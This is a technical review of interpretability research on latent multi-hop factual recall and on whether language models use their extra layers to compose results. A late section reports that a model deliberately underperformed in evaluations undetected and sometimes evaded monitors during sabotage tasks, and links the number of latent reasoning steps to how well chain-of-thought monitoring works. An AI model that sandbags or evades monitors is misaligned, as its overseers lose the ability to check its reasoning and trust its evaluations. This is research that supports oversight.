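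Models trained from scratch on invented facts look up the steps of such chains in successive layers. A model trained on ordinary text might do the same, but its training text also contains many sentences that mention both Dallas and Austin, and that association alone could produce the answer. Researchers therefore look for a representation of Texas inside the model, then change it and see whether the answer changes.

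### Detecting the intermediate answer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used a method called Patchscopes, which turns an internal vector into readable text. For the Dallas question it works like this:

1. Run the model on "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and save the residual stream at "Dallas" after some layer.
2. Run the model on another prompt, which lists a few names with a short description of each and ends with the placeholder "x".
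3. Replace the vector at "x" with the saved one and let the model continue the text.
4. If the continuation is about Texas, count Texas as present in the saved vector.

Repeating this for every layer gives the earliest one at which Texas can be decoded.

An early detection of "Texas" may not mean that the vector encodes it. Biran and colleagues inserted each saved vector at every layer of the other run and sampled three continuations each time, so in a model with 32 layers, each vector has about 96 chances to produce "Texas". The layers after the insertion also process the vector, so a vector that encoded only Dallas might still lead to "a city in Texas". Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used the same method but added filters, because vectors from early layers produce noisy text that can match a name by accident.

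As with probes, detecting Texas doesn't show that the model uses it, so researchers also have to alter it.

### The path through Texas and the shortcut beside it

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, located the steps of two-step recall in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They first trained a replacement for the model's MLPs that uses 30 million features. A feature is a unit that is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns fixed and added correction terms wherever the replacement differed from the original. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the output. This produced an attribution graph, which they simplified by keeping only the most important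 connections and grouping related features by hand.

The graph for the Dallas prompt contains several routes to the answer:

- The Dallas features, with some help from those for "state", activate features for Texas.
- In parallel, the features for "capital" activate features that promote the name of some capital.
- The Texas features and the capital-promoting features together raise the probability of "Austin", partly through features that promote this particular word.
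- A direct connection also runs from the Dallas features to the features that promote "Austin".

The direct connection is a shortcut that skips Texas. The model therefore combines two-step recall with a simple association between the two cities.

A graph of the replacement model is a hypothesis about the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing feature groups in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the capital-promoting features but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the capital-promoting features, the model continued with something other than a capital.

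The most informative test replaced Texas. From a matching prompt about Oakland, Lindsey and colleagues identified the features for California. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on those for California. The model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements worked too:

| City in the matching prompt | What replaced Texas | Answer to the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|
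| Oakland | California | Sacramento |
| Savannah | Georgia | Atlanta |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | Victoria |
| Shanghai | China | Beijing |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | Constantinople |

The prompt contained "Dallas" in every case, so an association between Dallas and Austin could not have produced "Sacramento". Later parts of the model must have looked up the capital of whatever place the intermediate features represented. Some replacements that were not US states had to be switched on more strongly, which Lindsey and colleagues think may mean they fit the circuit less naturally.

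The swaps don't show how much each route contributes in a normal run. The researchers chose the strength of each change, and a strong enough push toward California could overwhelm a shortcut that normally contributes a lot. The Dallas prompt was also chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not that it is typical.

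The graph also doesn't reliably show how many layers the recall takes. The replacement features can write to several later layers at once, so work that the original model spreads over many layers may appear as one step. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't show how the model determines which position a head reads from.

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), whose prompts included the Dallas and Oakland questions, gives a rough idea of the order of the steps. Features that carried over when the city changed were at layer 6.3 on average, while features that promote a particular output word were at layer 16.4. This is consistent with a model that processes the question first and chooses a word later, but it doesn't show at which layer the model gets from Dallas to Texas.

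### When the first step finishes too late

Biran and colleagues had looked for that moment a year earlier, in six models that are now several generations old. They built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To remove questions that a model could answer without the intermediate step, they gave each model two shortened versions of every question. For the Dallas question, these would be "the capital of the state containing" and "the capital of Dallas". If a model gave the right answer to either one, they dropped the question for that model.

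They then compared correct answers with failures where the model answered each half correctly by itself but got the whole question wrong. For example, a model might correctly complete "Dallas is in the state of" and "the capital of Texas is", but fail to answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

In both groups, the intermediate answer usually appeared at the first entity (here, "Dallas") in the early layers. Information then moved to the last token, mostly in the middle layers, and the final answer appeared there in the middle or upper layers. Biran and colleagues detected this movement by blocking attention from the last token to the first entity over seven layers at a time, and by searching the last token for the intermediate answer.

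Because each layer can use only the facts in its own weights, the second step can fail if the first finishes too late. For example, a hypothetical 32-layer model might be able to retrieve the capital of Texas only in layers 8 to 16. If it finds Texas at layer 6, the later lookup can succeed. If it finds Texas only at layer 18, the layers that could supply "Austin" have already run. The same model can still complete "the capital of Texas is" correctly, because Texas is in the prompt.

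To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues fed later states back into earlier layers, a method they call back-patching:

1. Run the model on the question and save the residual stream at one position after a later layer.
2. Run the same question again, and insert the saved vector at the same position in an earlier layer.
3. Let the model continue from there and generate an answer.

If the saved vector encodes Texas, the earlier layers can use it to look up the capital. The method adds no weights and requires no training. The table shows how often the method corrected a wrong answer and the average layer at which the intermediate answer first appeared.

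| Model (layers) | Intermediate answer appears, correct cases | Intermediate answer appears, failures | Repaired by patching the first entity | Repaired by patching the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
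| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

These repair rates are generous because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if any combination of a later and an earlier layer gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations, and some may succeed by luck. Correct answers stayed correct in 100% of cases under the same criterion, which required only one combination to preserve the answer. A good control would insert unrelated vectors at the same number of combinations and count how often the model answers correctly. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

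The layers at which patching succeeded are better evidence for the explanation than the number of successes. In LLaMA 2 13B, patching the last token worked best when the vector came from an upper layer and went into a low one, as the explanation predicts. But this patching gives the model extra sequential steps as well as renewed access to facts stored in early layers, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped.

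The timing evidence is weaker. In four of the six models, the intermediate answer appeared later in failures than in correct cases, but the difference was clear in only some of them. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier. The intermediate answer could be decoded in 41% to 78% of failures, so in many failures the model had already found an intermediate answer such as Texas. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that higher layers often don't use an intermediate answer even when the model has retrieved it correctly.

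These results don't show that 32 layers are too few to recall two facts in sequence. A model of the same depth could succeed if training had also made the capital of Texas available in later layers. Completing the first step too late explains why a particular model did not learn to answer some questions. A deeper model might fail in the same way if the facts it needs for the second step are available only in layers before the first step finishes.

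### Final answers that appear early

Does each fact in a longer chain get its own group of layers? Liu and colleagues tested this on questions with two, three and four facts, using only questions for which the model got the whole chain and every single fact right. These are the average layers at which Patchscopes first found each answer in Llama 3 8B:

| Facts in the chain | First intermediate answer, at the first entity | Final answer, at the last token |
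|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

With two facts, the intermediate answer (the equivalent of Texas) appears well before the final answer (the equivalent of Austin), as expected. With four facts, the final answer appears before the first intermediate answer. A model that had to finish each lookup before starting the next could not produce this order.

Liu and colleagues propose that early MLP layers recall many facts related to the words in the question, including facts from the end of the chain, and that later attention layers select among them. On this account, some words in a long question suggest the answer before the model has worked out the intermediate steps.

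The reversal may apply only to some models and questions. In GPT-J, the other model in the study, the final answer still appeared after the first intermediate one on average at all three lengths, though only 42 four-fact questions qualified for that model. Requiring the model to get each individual fact right also doesn't exclude questions where it can guess the final answer directly from the first entity, so some of the early answers may come from shortcuts like the one between Dallas and Austin. For questions with two facts, the study found the same order as Biran and colleagues.

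### Recall tests without written reasoning

Most current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. A test of how many facts a model can chain within its layers therefore has to make the model answer immediately. It also has to exclude memorized answers. The Dallas question would be a bad choice because the word "Dallas" alone makes "Austin" likely.

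In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions whose first entity and final answer might have appeared together in training. The best models reached 80% when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

Another way to exclude memorized answers is to invent the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts. Without written reasoning, the models did no better than chance at combining two made-up facts, but they could combine a made-up fact with a real one. A model with enough layers can therefore still fail at two-step recall for reasons related to how it learned the facts. Tests with invented facts may underestimate what models do with ordinary knowledge.

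In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) used real facts but linked them through numbers, so that the start of a question is little help in guessing its answer. For example, one question is which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. He chose question types where always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which in practice work like another name for the person.

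| Model | Text added after the question | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Numbers from 1 to 300 | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | None | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Numbers from 1 to 300 | 31% | 7% |

Every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance on four facts. GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7% on two facts and 3.9% on three. However, Claude Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

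The added numbers carry no information about the question, but they give the model 300 more positions at which to compute in parallel. The number of layers still limits the longest chain of computation. The improvement suggests that these models had some unused depth, and that part of their difficulty was having too little parallel computation to retrieve facts.

Greenblatt checked that Opus 4.5 knew the facts it had to chain. It answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full chains when it was allowed to reason in writing. He also put tables of all the possible facts into the prompt, so that the model only had to match text. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 solved every two-step and three-step chain and more than 75% of those with four steps. It evidently has enough layers for four lookups in a row, at least when the facts are in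 the prompt, though chaining facts from its weights is harder.

The scores also depend on which facts the questions use. Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on two-fact questions about better-known facts, so the 31% reflects the choice of facts as much as the number of steps. The Gemini results are also uncertain because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt instead supplied the beginning of the answer and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. He estimates a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the scores. The chance-level results on four-fact questions support his estimate, since a model using hidden reasoning should have solved those too.

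#### GPT-6 Astra

*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, September 2026) compares OpenAI's new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts. Subramani had just written many of the prompts himself, which makes memorized answers unlikely, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any response. In a series of four prompts, each adds a step to the one before. In the shortest, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The longer versions describe Belgrade indirectly.

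| How the prompt identifies the city | Steps, including counting the letters | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital along the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| As above, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| As above, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani, who calls the study unsystematic, puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five steps and Sol's at two to three. The percentages come from asking the same question 20 or 50 times, so they measure how reliably a model answers that question, not what share of similar questions it can answer. Guessing could also raise the scores. Most surnames have four to ten letters, which leaves only about seven likely elements, so 20% on the longest version is not much better than guessing. Astra's lead over Sol on the shorter versions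 is much too large to be explained this way.

A change in architecture may have contributed. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that Astra is a looped transformer and adds that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of this design. Subramani thinks looping may help recall in particular, because each repetition gives the model another chance to retrieve facts from its early layers. Back-patching does something similar by hand, and if looping works this way, it would fix failures caused by a late first step. But Astra also differs from Sol in its training and many other ways, so comparing the two can't show whether looping caused the improvement. OpenAI attributes it to a more capable model rather than to looping.

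### Written reasoning as extra sequential steps

A model that is allowed to write out intermediate steps before it answers can avoid the problem of finishing the first step too late. If asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it might first write "Dallas is in Texas." "Texas" is then a token in its input, available from the first layer. The model now has a complete forward pass to look up the capital, even if it originally found Texas too late to do so.

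Each written token is the result of a full forward pass and becomes input to the next one. In a model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain of layers is therefore

$$L \times (T + 1).$$

A model with 32 layers that writes ten tokens before answering can use 352 layers in sequence, compared with 32 for an immediate answer. The 300 numbers in Greenblatt's test don't add sequential layers because he fixed them in advance, so they can't pass a result from the last layer back to the first. Tokens the model writes can, but each one conveys at most about 16 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, whereas a looped model passes a vector of thousands of numbers back to its earlier layers.

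Written reasoning also lets people and automated monitors check how a model reached a decision. *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning*, which reports the experiments with made-up facts, explains that such checks are reliable only if models need to write their reasoning down. If a plan takes ten dependent steps and the model can do only three without writing, some of the plan has to appear in the text. A model that can do more steps within its layers can leave more of them out of the text.

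Accuracy on chains of unrelated facts is only a rough measure of this. Greenblatt expects the facts a model would need for sabotage to be more closely related to one another than an element is to Tesla's age at death, which would make them easier to combine. Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* uses math problems instead. It estimates the human solving time at which a model that has to answer immediately gets half of the problems right. Opus 4.5 estimated the human times. According to Subramani, early results put Astra at about 30 minutes and previous models at two to three minutes. He first suspected that the problems had been in Astra's training data, but thought this less likely after seeing its answers to new questions he had written.

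OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Which tasks those are depends on how many steps a model can do without writing them down. Subramani guesses that simple cases of deliberate underperformance need no more than three.

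## Measuring whether large models use extra layers to build on earlier results

Deeper language models tend to score better, and extra layers could help in two ways. They could compose results, using the output of earlier layers to compute something a shallower model cannot. Or they could refine, making many small corrections to a prediction that a shallower model would reach less precisely. If large models mostly refine, many performance gaps between deeper and shallower models will not come from an extra level of composition.

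In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) make the best-developed case for refinement. They first found that depth was a highly significant predictor of the score across 132 models from a public leaderboard, even after they controlled for the width of the residual stream and of the MLPs. But when they looked inside Llama 3.1 and Qwen models, they found little sign that the later layers build on one another.

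### Skipping one layer

Most of their experiments use Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten random problems from GSM8K, a grade-school maths dataset. They chose maths because earlier studies had found it the most sensitive to changes in the layers, so composition should be easiest to find there.

Their simplest measure is how much each layer changes the residual stream. With $h_l$ for the stream that enters layer $l$ and $c_l$ for what the layer adds, the relative contribution is

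$$\frac{\lVert c_l \rVert_2}{\lVert h_l \rVert_2}.$$

The size of each layer's addition to the residual stream falls sharply near the middle of the model and rises again only in the last few layers. Most layers in the first half write vectors that partly cancel what is already in the stream, while those in the second half mostly strengthen it. These measurements only hint at whether later layers build on earlier results, because a small addition can still contain an important result.

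The next test is causal:

1. Run the model on a problem and record what every layer adds to the stream.
2. Run it again without layer $s$, so that the next layer receives the stream as it was before $s$.
3. Measure how much the contribution of each later layer $l$ has changed.

With $\bar{c}_l$ for the contribution in the second run, the effect is

$$e(s,l) = \max \frac{\lVert c_l - \bar{c}_l \rVert_2}{\lVert c_l \rVert_2}.$$

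A value of 0 means layer $l$ writes exactly what it wrote before, and 1 means the change is as large as the layer's original contribution. Csordás and colleagues took the maximum over all tokens and problems instead of an average because a model might need some late layers only rarely, for an unusually deep computation.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the computations of later layers a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little but affected the model's predictions about as much. The late layers therefore matter for the predictions, but mostly work independently of one another.

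In a second version, the researchers skipped a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effect only on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. If the other second-half layers had computed something for later use, later tokens could have read it through attention.

However, this version can miss real composition. In the 12-layer model that Yao and colleagues trained on chains of facts, the successive lookups all affected the stream at the last position before the answer, so skipping one could change the answer without changing anything at later positions. The first version includes the current position, so it is more relevant to chains of this type.

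Csordás and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the late layers do instead. This method applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. From about the middle layer onward, this prediction moved quickly toward the final one. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) repeated the skipping test on protein sequence models and also found that later layers had weak effects on the remaining computation, so the pattern is not specific to text.

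#### Pairs of layers that depend on each other

The same researchers also found evidence of composition. They removed one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer, left everything else unchanged, and measured how the later layer's output changed. Most pairs of layers showed little direct dependence, but some showed much more, including pairs whose layers were far apart. In a few pairs, the earlier layer affected the later one across token positions, as a previous-token head affects an induction head.

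Qwen 3 32B also differed from the other models. Its early layers hardly used one another's results from previous positions. Then, around layer 40, a single layer combined much of what the earlier layers had computed.

Pairs of layers with low scores may still involve some composition, because the measure treats a layer as a whole. A layer in a large model has dozens of heads and an MLP. If one head supplies 5% of the layer's output and loses its input, the score may be only about 0.05, although that head could be essential for a particular token.

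The result also concerns only the second half of the layers. The first half of Llama 3.1 70B has 40 layers that do affect one another, far more than a chain of three or four heads requires.

### Do longer chains use later layers?

If a model solves a problem step by step within its layers, problems with more steps should make later layers more important. Csordás and colleagues summarized this in a depth score. For each layer $l$, they averaged its effect on all later layers at future positions to get an importance $e_l$, then took the average layer number weighted by importance:

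$$d = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\, e_l}{\sum_{m=1}^{L} e_m}.$$

In a four-layer model with importances 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If all four layers were equally important, it would be 2.5.

They calculated the score on MQuAKE, whose questions chain a known number of facts, and on MATH, whose competition problems are labeled by difficulty level. They used 20 random examples for each number of facts and each difficulty level. The score did not rise with the number of facts or with difficulty.

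A small increase would be hard to see in this test. Suppose only the first 40 layers of an 80-layer model matter, all equally, and a longer chain requires one more layer. The score would rise from 20.5 to 21. With 20 examples, ordinary variation between questions could easily hide that. A random sample may also include questions the model can't answer, and it may not complete the chain on those.

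Another weakness of the MATH problems is that their answers normally include written working, so a difficult problem may need a longer answer without needing more steps in any one forward pass.

Csordás and colleagues also looked at individual problems. They replaced the stream at one token with an uninformative average after each layer to find how long the model needed that token. A model that solves an arithmetic problem step by step should stop needing the numbers for the first step at an earlier layer than those for the last. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers stayed important until about the middle layer. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear, but replacing the stream in the second half of the layers again had little effect. This is more direct evidence against step-by-step computation than the depth score, though it comes from a handful of examples.

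#### Answers with several tokens

The depth score combines all the tokens of an answer, which can differ a lot. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, to decode the residual stream after every layer of four models. They recorded the first layer at which the token the model eventually chose ranked top.

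For facts with three-token answers, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 of Pythia 6.9B, the second around layer 20, and the third around layer 12. For example, "City" is easy to predict once "New" and "York" are in the text. Averaging over the three tokens combines one that takes most of the model's 32 layers with two that take far fewer.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) makes the same criticism of the depth score and tests only single-token answers. Each story states a chain of family relations, and the model has to name the relation between two people. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The longer stories require five relations. The results partly contradict those of Csordás and colleagues. The evidence of adaptive depth is clearest in models fine-tuned with few constraints,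 so an unmodified language model may not use its layers in the same way.

In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied language models on 15 tasks that each combine two simpler ones. The two parts depended on different layers, and decoding the residual stream showed the models carrying them out in order. This is compatible with a flat depth score, because both steps may fit into a small part of the network.

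For each input, *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) searches for a sequence of layers that gives the right answer, where layers can be skipped or repeated. It reports that many easy inputs need only a short sequence, while harder ones tend to need more layers or repetitions. But allowing more complex sequences also gives the search more chances to find the right answer by luck, a problem it shares with back-patching.

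### Mapping a small model onto a larger one

Csordás and colleagues also asked whether a deeper model computes anything that a shallower one does not. They took Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48, and trained a linear map from every layer of the smaller model to every layer of the larger one. That makes 1,344 maps, which took 80 GPU-days to train. For a map $f_{lm}$ from layer $m$ of the small model to layer $l$ of the large one, the relative error is

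$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{\text{14B}} - f_{lm}(h_m^{\text{1.5B}}) \rVert_2}{\lVert h_l^{\text{14B}} \rVert_2}.$$

Layers at the same relative depth in the two models matched best, so layer 24 of the larger model would correspond roughly to layer 14 of the smaller one. If the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of its layers should instead have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model. The researchers conclude that the deeper model probably spreads the same computation over more layers.

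The match at the two ends is expected, because both models start with token vectors and end with predictions of the next token. The match in between is more informative, but the error is measured over the whole vector. A result that the large model computes for only a few tokens, or stores in a small part of the stream, would hardly affect it. The test also covers only one pair of models, which Csordás and colleagues list as a limitation. Even the smaller model has 28 layers, so it may already do most of the composition that helps predict its training text.

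### Effective depth in the Qwen 2.5 models

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned the idea of a transition between composition and refinement into numbers that can be compared across models. They defined effective depth, an estimate of how many layers do work that later computation builds on, in three ways:

- the layer where contributions stop cancelling parts of the stream and start strengthening it
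- the layer where the difference between the logit-lens prediction and the final prediction falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the five top-ranked tokens of the two predictions first overlap by more than 30%

They applied these measures to models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on three tasks: HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), GSM8K, and AIME24 (a high-school maths contest). The table gives the effective depth of the instruction-tuned models on the three tasks in that order.

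| Model (layers) | Contributions start strengthening the stream | Difference in predictions halves | Top five tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (28) | 16, 20, 19 | 21, 22, 23 | 23, 23, 23 |
| 7B (28) | 17, 20, 18 | 25, 25, 25 | 26, 26, 26 |
| 14B (48) | 27, 32, 30 | 40, 41, 42 | 45, 45, 45 |
| 32B (64) | 43, 46, 43 | 60, 58, 58 | 61, 60, 60 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the share of effective layers stays roughly constant as models grow, and that models don't use more depth on harder tasks. They also compared ordinary models with versions trained to write long chains of reasoning and found no consistent increase in effective layers. Such training apparently helps a model make better use of the text it writes without increasing the effective depth of each forward pass.

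The measures give different estimates of how much depth the models use. On HellaSwag, the effective depth of the 14B model is 58% of its layers by the first measure and 96% by the third. By the first measure, the effective depth of all four models is three to five layers higher on GSM8K than on HellaSwag. This pattern does not continue to the harder AIME24 problems, so it isn't clear evidence that the models use more depth for harder problems, but "no change" is too strong a conclusion.

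The second measure can be unstable. It gave a 1.5B model trained on long reasoning an effective depth of 1 on GSM8K and 24 on AIME24. Hu and colleagues acknowledge some instability in their measures. Another limitation is that the two measures based on the logit lens detect when the prediction settles, which doesn't show whether earlier layers built on one another.

### Early guesses and later corrections

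Gupta and colleagues found larger differences between types of token in ordinary text. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first became the top-ranked prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. The researchers used 100,000 pieces of text for each model and word type.

An early correct prediction doesn't always mean that a model has finished computing. In Pythia 6.9B, the first layer's top prediction is one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, but only about a third of final predictions are among those ten. A layer that often predicts "the" will sometimes be right just because "the" is common. Later layers replace about 80% of the first layer's predictions from this group.

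The researchers also found that in multiple-choice questions, the possible answers, such as A, B, C and D, reached the top ranks by the middle of the model, and the later layers then selected one. To test this, they took the residual stream from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and inserted it while the model was answering a question with four lettered options. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted it in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in later layers.

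By the later layers, the residual stream determines which answers are possible, and the remaining layers choose among them. Refining and composing can't always be clearly separated here. The late layers only re-rank existing candidates, which looks like refinement, but their choice still depends on earlier layers' results.

### Three ways to use many layers

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a network could use its depth and tests them using the streams inside existing models and the way loss falls as depth grows.

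| Regime | What additional layers do | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional assembly | Build new levels on earlier results | Simple inputs stop changing early; complex ones continue |
| Procedural assembly | Divide a smooth path into smaller steps | Each update gets smaller, and neighbouring updates point in similar directions |
| Ensemble averaging | Add similar estimates whose errors partly cancel | Each update gets smaller, and neighbouring updates are nearly unrelated |

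To tell these apart, the researchers ran Pythia 410M on about two million tokens of web text and measured the angle between the residual stream before and after each of its 24 layers. They plotted each token's 24 angles along the two directions of greatest variation, and the tokens formed two clusters. In the larger cluster, with 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers all turned the stream by similar amounts. The middle layers hardly changed the stream for the other 0.4%. The tokens they checked from this smaller cluster were the first tokens of documents.

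Deeper Pythia models also made smaller updates in each middle layer, and the average angle of these updates was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Updates in neighbouring layers were only weakly related, as ensemble averaging predicts. The first and last layers, however, made large changes at every model size.

These angles show how far each layer moves the stream, but not what it uses to compute the update. Induction is a useful check because Pythia 410M very probably has induction heads, like the multi-layer models that Olsson and colleagues examined. The first token of a document has no earlier text to copy from, so tokens that the model predicts by induction almost certainly belong to the 99.6%. Uniform updates across the middle layers are therefore compatible with composition.

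#### The fitted exponent

To estimate how depth affects loss, Liu and colleagues used data from Chinchilla, a set of language models that DeepMind trained at many sizes. With $m$ for width, $\ell$ for the number of layers and $D$ for the number of training tokens, they fitted

$$\text{loss} = L_0 + A\,m^{-a} + B\,\ell^{-b} + C\,D^{-c}.$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited width, depth and data. The researchers fitted $L_0$, the constants $A$, $B$ and $C$, and the exponents $a$, $b$ and $c$ to 203 data points, after leaving out the 40 with the highest losses. The depth exponent $b$ was 1.2 ± 0.3. Within that range, doubling the number of layers removes 46% to 65% of the part of the loss that depends on depth.

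An exponent near 1 is what averaging predicts. Suppose each of $\ell$ layers contributes an independent error of size about $1/\ell$. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number:

$$\sqrt{\ell} \times \frac{1}{\ell} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}.$$

Near the best prediction, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it is proportional to $1/\ell$. For a smooth path divided into steps, each step's error is about $1/\ell^2$, and the same argument gives a loss proportional to $1/\ell^3$.

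Liu and colleagues checked both predictions by training small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer one. When the large network's layers had unrelated weights, the exponent was close to 1. When they all had the same weights, it was near 1 early on but approached 3 after enough training. These networks had no attention, so the experiment doesn't test composition through chains of heads.

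The exponent for real models is also hard to estimate because wider Chinchilla models tend to be deeper too, which makes the effects of width and depth difficult to separate. This may be why the uncertainty for depth is almost four times that for width, whose exponent is 0.98 ± 0.08. When the researchers repeated the fit on random resamples of the data, they got a depth exponent of 1.01 with a standard deviation of only 0.02. Because the two uncertainty estimates differ so much, the wider range is safer to rely on.

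Composition would also produce an exponent of exactly 1 if tasks that need more than $\ell$ layers accounted for a share of the loss proportional to $1/\ell$, so even that exponent would not identify the mechanism. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude other mechanisms. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) offers a possible reason for averaging, arguing that the nonlinearity of attention lets layers act like an ensemble.

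#### Groups of layers

Liu and colleagues also allow for a mixture of composition and averaging, in which groups of layers perform different steps and the layers within a group average out one another's errors. They illustrate this with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which Pythia 12B should complete with "Seattle". They corrupted the landmark's name, then restored the original stream at one position and layer at a time. Restoring it at layers in either of two groups brought the answer back. The earlier group appears to retrieve information about the Space Needle, and the later one to extract the city.

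This would explain how a model can recall two facts in sequence even though most neighbouring layers do similar work. Adding layers would also have different effects in small and large models. A fourth layer in a three-layer model could provide a new step, but an 81st layer in an 80-layer model would more likely join an existing group of layers that do similar work.

### What happens when layers are removed

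Another way to study depth is to remove layers and see which tasks lose the most accuracy, usually maths. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) found that removing a critical layer from 7B and 8B models reduced maths accuracy by 60% to 80%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest reductions were only 10% to 30%. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found a smaller effect on multiple-choice maths questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where removing a layer lowered accuracy by at most about six percentage points. However, the sensitive layers covered more of the network than on HellaSwag.

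A long maths solution can also fail because of one wrong token. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested this with 200 simple problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, scoring only the first token of the answer. Removing one layer near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B still caused large drops in accuracy, so the length of solutions doesn't explain the whole effect. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing layer 23 of 28 caused many more unmatched brackets in code, which shows that a late layer can be important for a structured task.

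The researchers also retrained models on GSM8K after removing several layers. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, and Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%. Before pruning, they had scored 79.3% and 89.4%. Retraining restored about two-thirds of what Llama had lost. Much of the initial drop therefore did not reflect a need for that many layers. The remaining gap might reflect missing computational steps, but pruning also removes weights, and the retraining may have been too short.

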